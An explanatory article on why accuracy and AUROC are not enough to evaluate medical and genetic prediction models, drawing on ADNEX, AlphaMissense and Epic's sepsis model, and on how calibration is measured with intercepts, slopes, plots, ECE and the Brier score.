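# Why accuracy is not enough for AI in medicine and biology, and how calibrated confidence is measured

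## What a medical or biological prediction has to tell its user

A predictive model in medicine or biology uses measurements of a case, such as a patient, a tissue sample or a stretch of DNA, to estimate something not yet known about it. A diagnostic model estimates a patient's present condition, and a prognostic model estimates what will happen later, such as whether the patient will be alive in five years. Some models are regression equations with six inputs and others are deep neural networks, but researchers test both by comparing their outputs with what turned out to be true.

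Published tests mostly report how well a model separates the sick from the healthy. A doctor deciding about one patient, or a geneticist about one mutation, also needs to know how likely that particular answer is to be right, and whether that is likely enough to act on. Statisticians have objected since at least the 1970s that measures of separation leave this out.

### A tumour and a mutation

Suppose an ultrasound scan shows a mass on a woman's ovary. If it is malignant, she needs advanced surgery, preferably at a cancer centre, where patients with ovarian cancer do better. If it is benign, that operation is a needless burden. The surgeon has to choose the treatment before anyone can examine the tissue under a microscope.

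Some national guidelines still recommend the Risk of Malignancy Index (RMI) for this choice. Its developers published it in 1990, based on data from 143 patients. It combines the blood marker CA125, menopausal status and five ultrasound features into a *score* from zero upwards, and doctors commonly treat 200 as the threshold for high risk. A higher score is worse, but a surgeon cannot tell from the score alone how probable cancer is. Van Calster, Valentin and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer*, compared scores with outcomes and found that a score of 200 corresponded to an average malignancy risk of 45–50%.

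A newer model, ADNEX (Assessment of Different Neoplasias in the Adnexa, from 2014), outputs a *probability*. It uses nine inputs, including age, the size of the mass and how much of it is solid, to estimate the chance that the tumour is benign and the chance of each of four kinds of malignancy. The sum of those four is the risk of cancer. An international consensus statement recommends a cut-off of 10%, which turns the probability into a *class*, high risk or low risk. A woman at 11% and a woman at 95% are both classed as high risk.

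*Head-to-head comparison of the RMI and ADNEX models* (Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies that had run both models on the same patients. At the usual cut-offs, ADNEX flagged 93% of the cancers and RMI 61%. ADNEX is the better model, but that comparison overstates its advantage, because a cut-off at 10% risk catches more cancers than one near 50% but also causes more false alarms. The 2020 study found that when both models were set to correctly classify 90% of the benign tumours, ADNEX caught 87% of the cancers and RMI 70%.

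The biological example is a missense variant, a change in DNA that swaps one amino acid for another in a protein. Some missense variants cause inherited disease and many do nothing. Google DeepMind (2023) put the number of possible missense variants at 71 million. Geneticists had seen more than 4 million of them in people, and experts had classified only 2% of those seen. The company's model AlphaMissense gives each variant a score between 0 and 1. According to *Understanding pathogenicity scores from AlphaMissense*, a training page from the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), the raw output passes through a logistic regression trained on ClinVar, a public database of variant classifications, so that users can read 0.8 as an 80% chance that the variant is pathogenic, or disease-causing. Variants that score below 0.34 are classed as "likely benign", those above 0.564 as "likely pathogenic",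 and those in between as uncertain.

That class is not a diagnosis, because clinical geneticists use "likely pathogenic" differently. Under the guideline that American professional bodies issued in 2015, a variant is "likely pathogenic" if all the evidence together makes it more than 90% certain to cause disease (Harrison and Rehm, 2019, *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?*). Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, tested AlphaMissense against that clinical standard. The tool's 0.564 cut-off was too low for even the weakest grade of evidence, which starts at 0.792. AlphaMissense therefore labels a variant scoring 0.70 "likely pathogenic", but in the clinic that score is not evidence either way.

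### The basic terms in one group of patients

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, worked through the standard measures on 894 women who had surgery for an ovarian tumour. With the cut-off at 10%, ADNEX sorted them like this:

| | Tumour malignant | Tumour benign |
|---|---|---|
| ADNEX risk 10% or more | 414 | 164 |
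| ADNEX risk below 10% | 20 | 296 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all cases that the model classifies correctly, here 710 of 894, or 79%. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom the model clears, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Sensitivity and specificity both start from the final diagnosis, which the surgeon does not have yet. When the model flags a patient, the surgeon can use the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged people who have the disease. Of the 578 women whom ADNEX flagged, 414 had cancer, or 72%.

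*Prevalence* is the share of the group that has the disease. It was 49% here, and the positive predictive value depends heavily on it. If only 50 of 1,000 women had cancer, ADNEX with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 48 of those 50 along with 339 women whose tumours are benign, and the positive predictive value would drop to 12%.

The *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that the model gives a random woman with cancer a higher risk than a random woman without it. ADNEX scored 0.91, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Statisticians call this ability to rank *discrimination*. *Calibration* is a separate property, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of women given a 20% risk should turn out to have cancer. ADNEX did less well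 on calibration, as its probabilities added up to about 353 cancers in this group, but there were 434.

A *decision threshold* is the probability above which someone acts. A 10% threshold for advanced surgery means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer. In discussions with the ADNEX group, clinicians from different countries judged thresholds of 5% to 40% reasonable. RMI's traditional cut-off, at 45–50%, is above that range.

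ADNEX's developers used data from patients seen between 1999 and 2012, and the 894 women were seen between 2015 and 2019. Testing a finished model on people from another place, time or setting is called *external validation*. *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer*, a systematic review, covers 47 such studies of ADNEX and 17,007 tumours. Models need this testing because of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) separates changes in the patients' features, such as being older or coming from a hospital with other scanners, from changes in how common the disease is. The example of 1,000 imaginary women above shows how much damage a change in prevalence can do by itself.

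### What more data can and cannot remove

Even a perfectly calibrated risk of 0.3 of dying within five years cannot tell a patient whether they will be among those who die. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, imagine the doctor explaining that of 100 people with the same characteristics, 70 would probably be alive in five years and 30 would not. The remaining uncertainty about the patient's own outcome is called *aleatoric*. It comes from chance in the disease itself or from noise in the measurements, and adding more patients to the training data does not reduce it.

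*Epistemic* uncertainty is uncertainty about the 0.3 itself. Another sample of patients, or another sensible way of building the model, might have produced 0.2 or 0.5. Kompa and colleagues illustrated this by resampling a heart-disease dataset 1,000 times and training a new model on each version. Two patients had average risks of 55% and 65%, but the estimates for one varied twice as much as for the other (standard deviations of 15.3 and 7.6 percentage points). A doctor who saw only the averages would not know this. A member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, told Riley and colleagues about a consultant's estimate of a 70% chance of survival, and now wondered "how reliable that figure could possibly have been".

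Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) show in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that more data removes only part of epistemic uncertainty, although people often describe it as the part that more data would remove. They set aside 100 real patients with ovarian tumours and trained 59,400 models to estimate each patient's risk of cancer. The models came from 33 ways of building the equation or decision trees, six ways of defining the measurements and filling gaps in them, three hospitals as the source of training patients, and 100 random training samples for every combination. The training patients were synthetic, so the team could make the samples as large as they liked. They measured how widely the estimates for a single patient spread (the width of the middle 95%, averaged over patients) and how many models disagreed with the majority about surgery.

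| What varied | Training patients | Spread in one patient's risk | Models that disagreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample only | 400 | 0.22 | 6% |
| Random sample only | 10,000 | 0.04 | 1% |
| Sample, model, measurements and hospital | 400 | 0.46 | 12% |
| Sample, model, measurements and hospital | 10,000 | 0.39 | 11% |

Adding more patients nearly eliminated the variation due to sampling but barely reduced the rest. The average AUROC stayed at 0.92 or 0.93, so a reader could not have detected the remaining spread from the usual performance figures. Some of that spread reflects differences between good and mediocre models (individual AUROCs ran from 0.83 to 0.98 with 10,000 patients), and estimates from two equally good models would probably be closer together. However, the team never varied the six predictors, which would have pushed the estimates further apart.

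The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is also not always clear. Kompa and colleagues count measurement noise as irreducible, while Barreñada and colleagues count differences in how hospitals measure as epistemic, since common definitions and protocols would shrink them. In practice, a user needs to know whether another test, a better scan or a locally checked model would narrow the estimate, or whether there is no point in waiting.

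### Four demands on a prediction

Those who argue that accuracy is not enough say that a model's confidence must also match observed frequencies, be relevant to a decision, and hold for the case at hand. They also say that the prediction must rest on real biology rather than on an accident of the data. Clinical statisticians have argued for this longest, and machine-learning researchers and writers who draw on the philosophy of science have since joined them.

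In *The Measurement of Performance in Probabilistic Diagnosis*, Hilden, Habbema and Bjerregaard (1978) already required predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies. If a computer gives diagnoses a probability of 90%, they must prove right nine times in ten on average, neither more nor less. The researchers tried out their measures on computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal illness.

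Checking a prediction against the right answer assumes that somebody knows the right answer. Gitau (2026), a doctoral researcher who works on recognising plasma cells in bone marrow smears, questions that assumption in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* A diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, requires that at least 10% of the marrow cells be abnormal plasma cells, but experienced haematologists disagree about borderline cells. Drawing on Ludwik Fleck's 1935 work on how professional communities produce facts, Gitau argues that when two experts disagree, neither is simply wrong, because they apply slightly different versions of a standard that nobody has fully written down. If developers then settle each label by majority vote, the labels no longer show which cells were borderline, and an accuracy of 94% means agreement with a particular consensus. The same must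 be true of calibration, because a model's probabilities can exactly match the frequencies in the experts' labels and still reproduce the experts' mistakes.

Genetics has this problem too. Harrison and Rehm tested the 90% definition of "likely pathogenic" by following 36,808 classifications in ClinVar from 2016 to mid-2019. Laboratories revised 796 of them, moving 625 up to "pathogenic". Between 84% and 99% of the revised classifications held up, depending on how the 165 downgraded to "uncertain" are counted, which fits the definition reasonably well. But the laboratories had not revised the other 98%, and the revised classifications were checked only against a later opinion from the same laboratory.

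Gitau gives the example of a cell that a model rates 52% likely to be a plasma cell and 48% likely to be a precursor B-cell. Software often reports only the more likely label. Since the cell count can decide whether a patient starts chemotherapy, a pathologist would want to look at that cell, but has no reason to if the display just reads "plasma cell". Kompa and colleagues want models to be able to answer "I don't know" in such cases and hand them to a person. Van Calster and colleagues point out that even good discrimination and good calibration together do not show that a model helps with decisions about surgery. Showing that requires a measure that weighs a missed cancer against a needless operation.

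Gitau also cites Karl Popper, who held that scientific claims earn their standing by being open to refutation, and argues that a system that is always confident cannot be refuted from outside. This argument is hard to accept, because one expert with a microscope can contradict a prediction of "plasma cell" given without qualification, while it takes many cases to show that a confidence of 52% was wrong. Calibrated confidence is worth having because people can use it, and this reason doesn't depend on Popper.

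Users also need to know how well a model performs for the case at hand. Ben MacArthur and colleagues, whose *Nature Medicine* comment is the subject of the University of Southampton's *Unlocking the clinical potential of AI* (2023), ask for personalised measures of performance for each patient. Taken literally, nobody can supply them, because a risk is always a frequency in some group and, as Barreñada and colleagues point out, one woman belongs to countless groups. Adding a predictor changes the group, and with it the risk assigned to her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Van Calster and colleagues call calibration for every combination of inputs practically unachievable. But people can check a model in their own hospital or in a particular subgroup. For mutations, *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* compares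 score thresholds for single genes with thresholds for the whole genome.

Barreñada and colleagues still think a model that improves decisions on average is worth using, even when an equally useful rival would have advised a particular woman differently. But they want doctors to take the uncertainty into account when discussing the estimate with her. Riley and colleagues want every model to indicate how uncertain its estimates are, though they would let the doctor decide whether to tell a given patient.

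İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* that rare variants lack laboratory evidence, and that a prediction cannot replace an experiment on what the variant does. Asking the model for an explanation may not help, since many explanation methods show the correlations a model has learned rather than the mechanism in the cell.

Many authors use "trustworthy" to mean more than these four demands. İlgen and colleagues include data governance, reproducibility, systems that work together across hospitals, and human oversight. Others add fairness and privacy. Gitau adds accountability, and asks whether the clinician, the developer or the hospital is responsible when a clinician accepts an overconfident output without scrutiny. A model with excellent calibration could still fail on any of these. But fairness does overlap with confidence. Riley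 and colleagues note that risk estimates are less certain for people with rare characteristics or from groups that the development data represent poorly, and a single number per patient does not show this.

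## What accuracy and ranking scores leave out

When an outcome is rare, a model can have near-perfect accuracy and still miss nearly everyone who has it. Epic, whose medical record software many US hospitals use, offers a score for the risk of opioid addiction and overdose. Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) tested it on 704,768 patients in three health systems. Within a year, 2,362 of them overdosed or were diagnosed with opioid use disorder, and the score had flagged only 185 of those. Nearly all the other patients were correctly left unflagged, so the score's accuracy was still 99.3%, slightly below the 99.7% it would have had if it had flagged nobody.

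Researchers often report AUROC instead, partly because a rule that gives every patient the same score gets only 0.5. The opioid score had an AUROC of 0.815, which Hooker and colleagues called excellent. But it underestimated the risk for the patients who came to harm, an error that AUROC does not measure.

### What AUROC ignores

The ADNEX validation included 434 women with cancer and 460 without, which makes 199,640 possible pairs of one woman from each group. ADNEX gave the woman with cancer the higher risk in 91% of these pairs. This percentage doesn't depend on how far apart the two risks are or how high they are.

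Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that someone divides every ADNEX probability by 100. A woman at 95% moves to 0.95%, and a woman at 11% to 0.11%. The order of the women stays the same, so AUROC is still 0.91. But no estimated risk can now exceed 1%, so at the 10% threshold no woman would get advanced surgery, including the 434 with cancer. Unlike AUROC, accuracy would fall, from 79% to 51%.

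### How wrong probabilities can raise accuracy

Accuracy has a different fault, which statisticians describe using the idea of a *proper* measure. A measure is proper if no model has a better expected value than one that outputs the true probabilities. It is *strictly* proper if only the true probabilities achieve that best value. AUROC is only semi-proper, because the true probabilities and the same probabilities divided by 100 both achieve the best value.

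The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1. If a patient's true risk is *p* and the model outputs *q*, the expected squared difference is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Only the second term depends on *q*, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, meaning that only the true risk minimizes the expected score.

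Accuracy fails this test at most thresholds that doctors use. Suppose doctors operate when the risk of cancer is above 10%, and a woman's true risk is 20%. A model that outputs 20% flags her, which is correct for one in five women like her. A model that wrongly outputs 5% does not flag her, which is correct for four in five, so it gets the higher accuracy. But the 10% threshold was chosen because a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless operation. Accuracy counts the two errors equally, which is appropriate only when the threshold is 50%.

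F1, a popular alternative for rare outcomes, is the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity. It ignores the healthy people whom the model correctly cleared, and swapping the labels "disease" and "no disease" changes its value. The published version of the ADNEX analysis, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), assessed whether 32 measures were proper and whether they separated statistical performance from the value of decisions. F1 was the only measure that failed both criteria.

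A simulation by Van Calster and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. They wrote an equation for the risk of a disease affecting 30% of people and used it to generate 2,000 datasets of 1,000 simulated patients, so they knew each patient's true probability of disease. At a 10% threshold, the true probabilities had an accuracy of 41%. The team then distorted them by cutting every probability below 50% to a tenth of its value and raising the rest close to 100%. Accuracy rose to 74%. A different distortion raised F1 from 0.50 to 0.56. AUROC was 0.75 for all three sets of probabilities, but the true probabilities had the best Brier score.

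The same thing happened with real patients when the team *recalibrated* ADNEX, adjusting its probabilities to match how often cancer occurred among the 894 women. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity.

| | Original ADNEX | Recalibrated ADNEX |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged, of 434 | 414 | 427 |
| Benign tumours flagged, of 460 | 164 | 269 |
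| Accuracy | 79% | 69% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |

After recalibration, every strictly proper measure improved. Of the seven measures that summarise classification in one number, only the diagnostic odds ratio improved, and the other six got worse. The original model had underestimated risk in this group, so recalibration raised the probabilities and moved another 118 women above the 10% threshold. Thirteen of them (11%) had cancer, so as a group they belonged above it. The change caught 13 more cancers and added 105 false alarms. That is about eight false alarms per cancer, and up to nine are acceptable at a 10% threshold. Accuracy fell because it counts all errors equally, and there were 105 new errors and only 13 corrections. Net benefit, which weights the errors by the threshold, rose very slightly.

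The team recalibrated and tested the model on the same women, so some improvement in the Brier score was almost guaranteed. Accuracy fell by ten points despite this advantage.

### The dispute over rare outcomes

Many researchers distrust AUROC when few people have the disease, and prefer the *precision-recall curve*. It plots precision (another name for positive predictive value) against recall (another name for sensitivity) at every threshold, and the area under it is the AUPRC. The title of a 2015 paper by Saito and Rehmsmeier calls this plot "more informative than the ROC plot" for datasets where one outcome is rare.

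Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Duke Health's sepsis model on 205,005 emergency visits at another health system. AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96 at the four sites, but AUPRC was only 0.18 to 0.25. When 98 or 99 patients in 100 do not have sepsis, wrongly flagging even a small share of them can produce more false alerts than there are true cases. AUROC does not show this, so a hospital that saw only that score might expect most alerts to be right.

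Van Calster and colleagues reply that there are no grounds for calling AUROC misleading. It measures ranking, and AUPRC is lower because it measures something else. They also object that AUPRC has no clear interpretation, changes with prevalence and ignores the people correctly cleared, who matter in medicine because they are spared treatment. They think its supporters confuse the rarity of a disease, which depends on the population, with the harm of missing it, which depends on the decision. In the ADNEX data the two outcomes are almost equally common, yet a missed cancer counts nine times as much as a false alarm. They make no claim about tasks such as finding lesions in a scan, where the places the software correctly left unmarked can't be counted.

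AUPRC is awkward for comparisons because it depends on prevalence. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored a single model against three official definitions of sepsis in 198,494 hospital encounters.

| Definition of sepsis | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 (US hospital quality reporting) | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
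| Sepsis-3 (clinical research) | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Adult Sepsis Event (public health surveillance) | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The model does best on SEP-1 by AUROC but on Sepsis-3 by AUPRC. However, a model with no predictive ability has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence. The AUPRC figures are about 13, 8 and 6 times that baseline, and these ratios rank the sepsis definitions in the same order as AUROC.

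As supporters of AUPRC point out, AUROC alone doesn't show how many alerts are false. The positive predictive value at a hospital's chosen threshold shows this directly. AUPRC shows it poorly because it averages over thresholds that no hospital would use. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC with a calibration plot, a measure of decision value such as net benefit, and the spread of predicted risks among people with and without the disease.

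### The Epic Sepsis Model

The result of even a well-chosen measure depends on where, when and on which predictions it is calculated. The best-known example is Epic's sepsis model. Sepsis plays a part in a third of hospital deaths in the US and early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before doctors would notice the condition. Epic released its first model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model recalculates each patient's score several times an hour.

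Epic's fact sheet gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own medical centre and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. Sepsis occurred in 7% of all hospitalisations, and in only about one in eight of those with an alert.

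The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers said Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong. Epic and the Michigan team had defined the onset of sepsis differently, and Epic had relied on billing codes. The Michigan team had also discarded scores produced after a clinician had stepped in.

That second choice greatly affected the results. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the model's scores for 77,000 adults at the same centre. AUROC was 0.87 with predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, barely better than a coin toss, with only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Doctors order cultures and antibiotics when they already suspect sepsis,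 and these orders enter the record that the model uses. The team therefore suspected that the model's predictions reflected the doctors' suspicion. Any model would probably do somewhat worse on early predictions, because patients are harder to tell apart before they become very ill. Whatever caused the drop, a model with an AUROC of 0.53 is no use as an early warning.

AUROC scores are easy to misread. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from 2026, reports that the model "identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases". An AUROC of 0.87 does not measure the share of high-risk patients the model finds, which depends on the threshold for flagging them.

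The Epic sepsis model's performance also varied between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine linked hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

Most of the other Epic tools tested did somewhat better than the sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), by researchers at Northwell Health, pooled 22 external validations covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. As TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports, the highest mean AUROC was 0.79, for the index that warns of a patient's deterioration. The end-of-life index had 0.76, the readmission model 0.70, the sepsis model 0.65 and the model for missed appointments 0.62. The averages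 were consistently lower than Epic's own figures, and for three of the tools they fell below the uncertainty range Epic had reported.

Epic replied that most of these studies had tested its first-generation models, which is a fair point about sepsis. Version 2, from 2022, uses a different method that each hospital can train on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. Version 2 still had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 when the team counted only scores from before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, which are signs that they already suspect sepsis. As of August 2025, though, more than 100 organisations were still using version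 1.

The new figures may be a little high. Version 2 gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the team excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Doctors also saw the alerts, which may have prompted them to order the cultures and antibiotics that later defined a case as sepsis. The alerts can't explain much of the result, though, because Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 with the scores hidden from doctors and still found an AUROC of 0.89 using the same definition. When they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, AUROC fell to 0.75, but AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38, probably because sepsis was more common among the remaining encounters.

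Most of version 2's alerts were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. A higher AUROC did not always mean that a larger share of flagged patients had sepsis. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC, 0.92, and 20% of its flagged patients had sepsis. Oregon Health & Science University had an AUROC of 0.85, but 26% of its flagged patients had sepsis, because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

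The result also depends on whether researchers score patients or predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 both ways on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area, without training it locally. They first used only the highest score from each hospitalisation, taken from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole stay. That gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one. They then checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours. AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. When they also silenced the software for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do, AUROC was 0.53, because an early false alarm could suppress a later true one.

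Scoring by patient raises the model's score because it discards false alarms from earlier in the stays of people who later develop sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm. Still, 0.62 is unusually low. Dutta and colleagues also scored single predictions over eight hours and found 0.84, but their version was locally trained. They also seem to have pooled predictions from all hours, whereas Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour after admission and averaged the results. Most sepsis in the Boston data began within 12 hours of arrival, so a model can get a higher pooled score by rating new arrivals above patients who have been in hospital for days.

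## How calibration is measured and repaired

Two models can rank patients equally well and still lead to very different treatment decisions. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, two models that estimate the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. Their AUROCs were almost the same (0.771 and 0.776), but QRISK2 was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham's risk estimates were too high. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

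### Four levels of calibration

Statisticians distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before. The last column shows Van Calster and colleagues' results for ADNEX in the 894 women.

| Level | What has to match | Measure | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average predicted risk and overall frequency | Observed-to-expected ratio (ideally 1), calibration intercept (ideally 0) | 1.23 and 0.81 |
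| Weak | The spread of the risks as well | Calibration slope (ideally 1) | 0.93 |
| Moderate | Risk and frequency at every predicted risk | Calibration plot | Curve almost entirely above the diagonal |
| Strong | Risk and frequency for every combination of inputs | Out of reach; subgroup plots come closest | Plots by menopausal status |

Mean calibration compares the total number of observed cases with the total expected from the model's probabilities. For ADNEX, the totals were 434 observed cancers and 353 expected, a ratio of 1.23 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.29). A hospital that had planned its cancer operations from ADNEX's probabilities would have lacked places for almost one in five of the women who needed surgery.

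The *calibration intercept* measures the same error in log-odds. A risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. The intercept is the constant that must be added to every patient's log-odds to make the totals match. For ADNEX it was 0.81, which multiplies the odds by about 2.25. This correction raises a predicted risk of 5% to 11%, 10% to 20%, and 50% to 69%. The change matters most for a woman at 5%, because at a 10% threshold she would have had the smaller operation without it.

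For weak calibration, statisticians fit this equation to the patients' outcomes:

log-odds of the outcome = *a* + *b* × predicted log-odds

The number *b* is the *calibration slope*. If it is below 1, the predictions are too extreme: too high for patients at high risk and too low for patients at low risk. If it is above 1, they are too close to the average. (A table in the ADNEX paper's supplement reverses these two directions.) ADNEX's slope was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.05, so the spread of its predictions was about right, and predictions at both ends of the risk scale needed much the same correction.

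A slope well below 1 usually means that the model has learned noise in its training data. In an example from the 2019 paper, researchers tested a model for coronary artery disease on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The slope was 0.63 and the intercept −1.04, so the estimates were too extreme and too high. They were too high even though the disease was more common in Innsbruck (44%) than among the patients used to build the model (31%), so a difference in prevalence alone does not show which way a model will err.

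A *calibration plot* has predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. Researchers either plot a point for each of about ten equal groups of patients or draw a smooth curve. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. The plot can reveal errors that offset each other and so don't show up in the intercept and slope, such as risks that are too high in the middle of the range and too low at both ends. *Estimating disorder probability based on polygenic prediction using the BPC approach* gives an extreme case from genetics. A polygenic score, which adds up the effects of many DNA variants, can have a slope of 1 even when some of its values are below 0 or above 1 and therefore can't be probabilities.

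Calibration plots need a lot of data. The 2019 paper cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without, and calls reporting only the intercept and slope defensible for smaller datasets. Even in a large dataset, few people may have certain predicted risks. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, a study from Ontario, warns that readers can overinterpret a bend in the curve that is based on only a few people.

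### Calibration in one number

Several measures condense the plot into one number. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the *N* patients into groups. If group *k* has *n*ₖ patients, an average predicted risk *p*ₖ and an observed frequency *o*ₖ, then

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*o*ₖ − *p*ₖ|

The *integrated calibration index* (ICI) uses the smooth curve instead of groups. If *c*(*p*ᵢ) is the height of the curve at patient *i*'s predicted risk *p*ᵢ, then

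ICI = (1 / *N*) Σ |*c*(*p*ᵢ) − *p*ᵢ|

*Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI)* also defines E50 and E90, the median and the 90th percentile of the same differences. E90 is useful when the average difference is small but some patients get badly wrong estimates. For ADNEX, recalibration reduced ECE from 0.091 to 0.017 and the ICI from 0.094 to 0.014.

The Brier score needs neither groups nor a curve, because it compares each prediction with the patient's own outcome *y*ᵢ, coded 0 or 1:

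Brier score = (1 / *N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Suppose a model sorts 300 patients into three groups:

| Predicted risk | Patients | Expected events | Observed events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 80 |

The model predicts 150 events and 150 happen, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 1.00. But the predictions are too extreme, and the slope is 0.63, as in Innsbruck. The gaps between predicted and observed risk in the three groups are 0.10, 0 and 0.10, so ECE is 0.067. The Brier score is 0.197. Replacing the predictions with the observed rates of 20%, 50% and 80% lowers ECE to zero but the Brier score only to 0.190. The remaining 0.190 comes from uncertainty about which patients within each group will have the event, which recalibration can't reduce. Recalibration also leaves AUROC unchanged at 0.77.

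ECE depends heavily on how researchers group patients. If all 300 patients are in a single group, the average prediction and the observed frequency are both 50%, so the same faulty predictions have an ECE of zero.

Machine-learning papers often use a different version of ECE, which compares a model's confidence in its chosen answer with how often that answer is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used this version in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. It can hide an error like ADNEX's, because women given a 30% risk of malignancy and women given a 70% risk both count as predictions made with 70% confidence, the first of "benign" and the second of "malignant". If ADNEX's intercept applies, the true risks are 49% and 84%, so the answers are right 51% and 84% of the time. With equal numbers of women in each group, the average is 67%, close to the stated 70%, even though the predicted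 risks were too low by 19 and 14 points.

Chance also inflates ECE in small samples, because ECE adds up absolute gaps and random errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If every patient has a true risk of 20% and a model correctly predicts 20% for each, groups of ten will still show an average gap of about 0.10, slightly more than ADNEX's error before recalibration. With 1,000 patients per group, the gap would be 0.01. This inflation probably explains why the confidence interval for the recalibrated ADNEX's ECE, 0.019 to 0.050, lies entirely above the estimate of 0.017. The team obtained the interval by resampling the patients, which added noise.

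A model can also have a perfect ECE and still be useless. If it gives all 300 patients the average risk of 50%, ECE is zero, but AUROC is 0.5 and the Brier score is 0.25, worse than the overconfident model's 0.197. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 kinds of model on a standard collection of real datasets. A "model" that gives every case the average probability had the best average rank on a calibration index related to ECE. An evaluation therefore needs a measure of ranking alongside calibration, or a strictly proper measure such as the Brier score.

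The *Hosmer–Lemeshow test*, long popular in medical papers, is worse than any of these measures. It also groups patients by predicted risk, but its result is a p-value. Many researchers take a value above 0.05 to mean good calibration. For the 300 patients above, p is below 0.001. With the same percentages but only ten patients per group, p is about 0.5, although the model is just as miscalibrated. In a very large study, even a trivial error produces a tiny p-value. Van Calster and colleagues call the test outdated.

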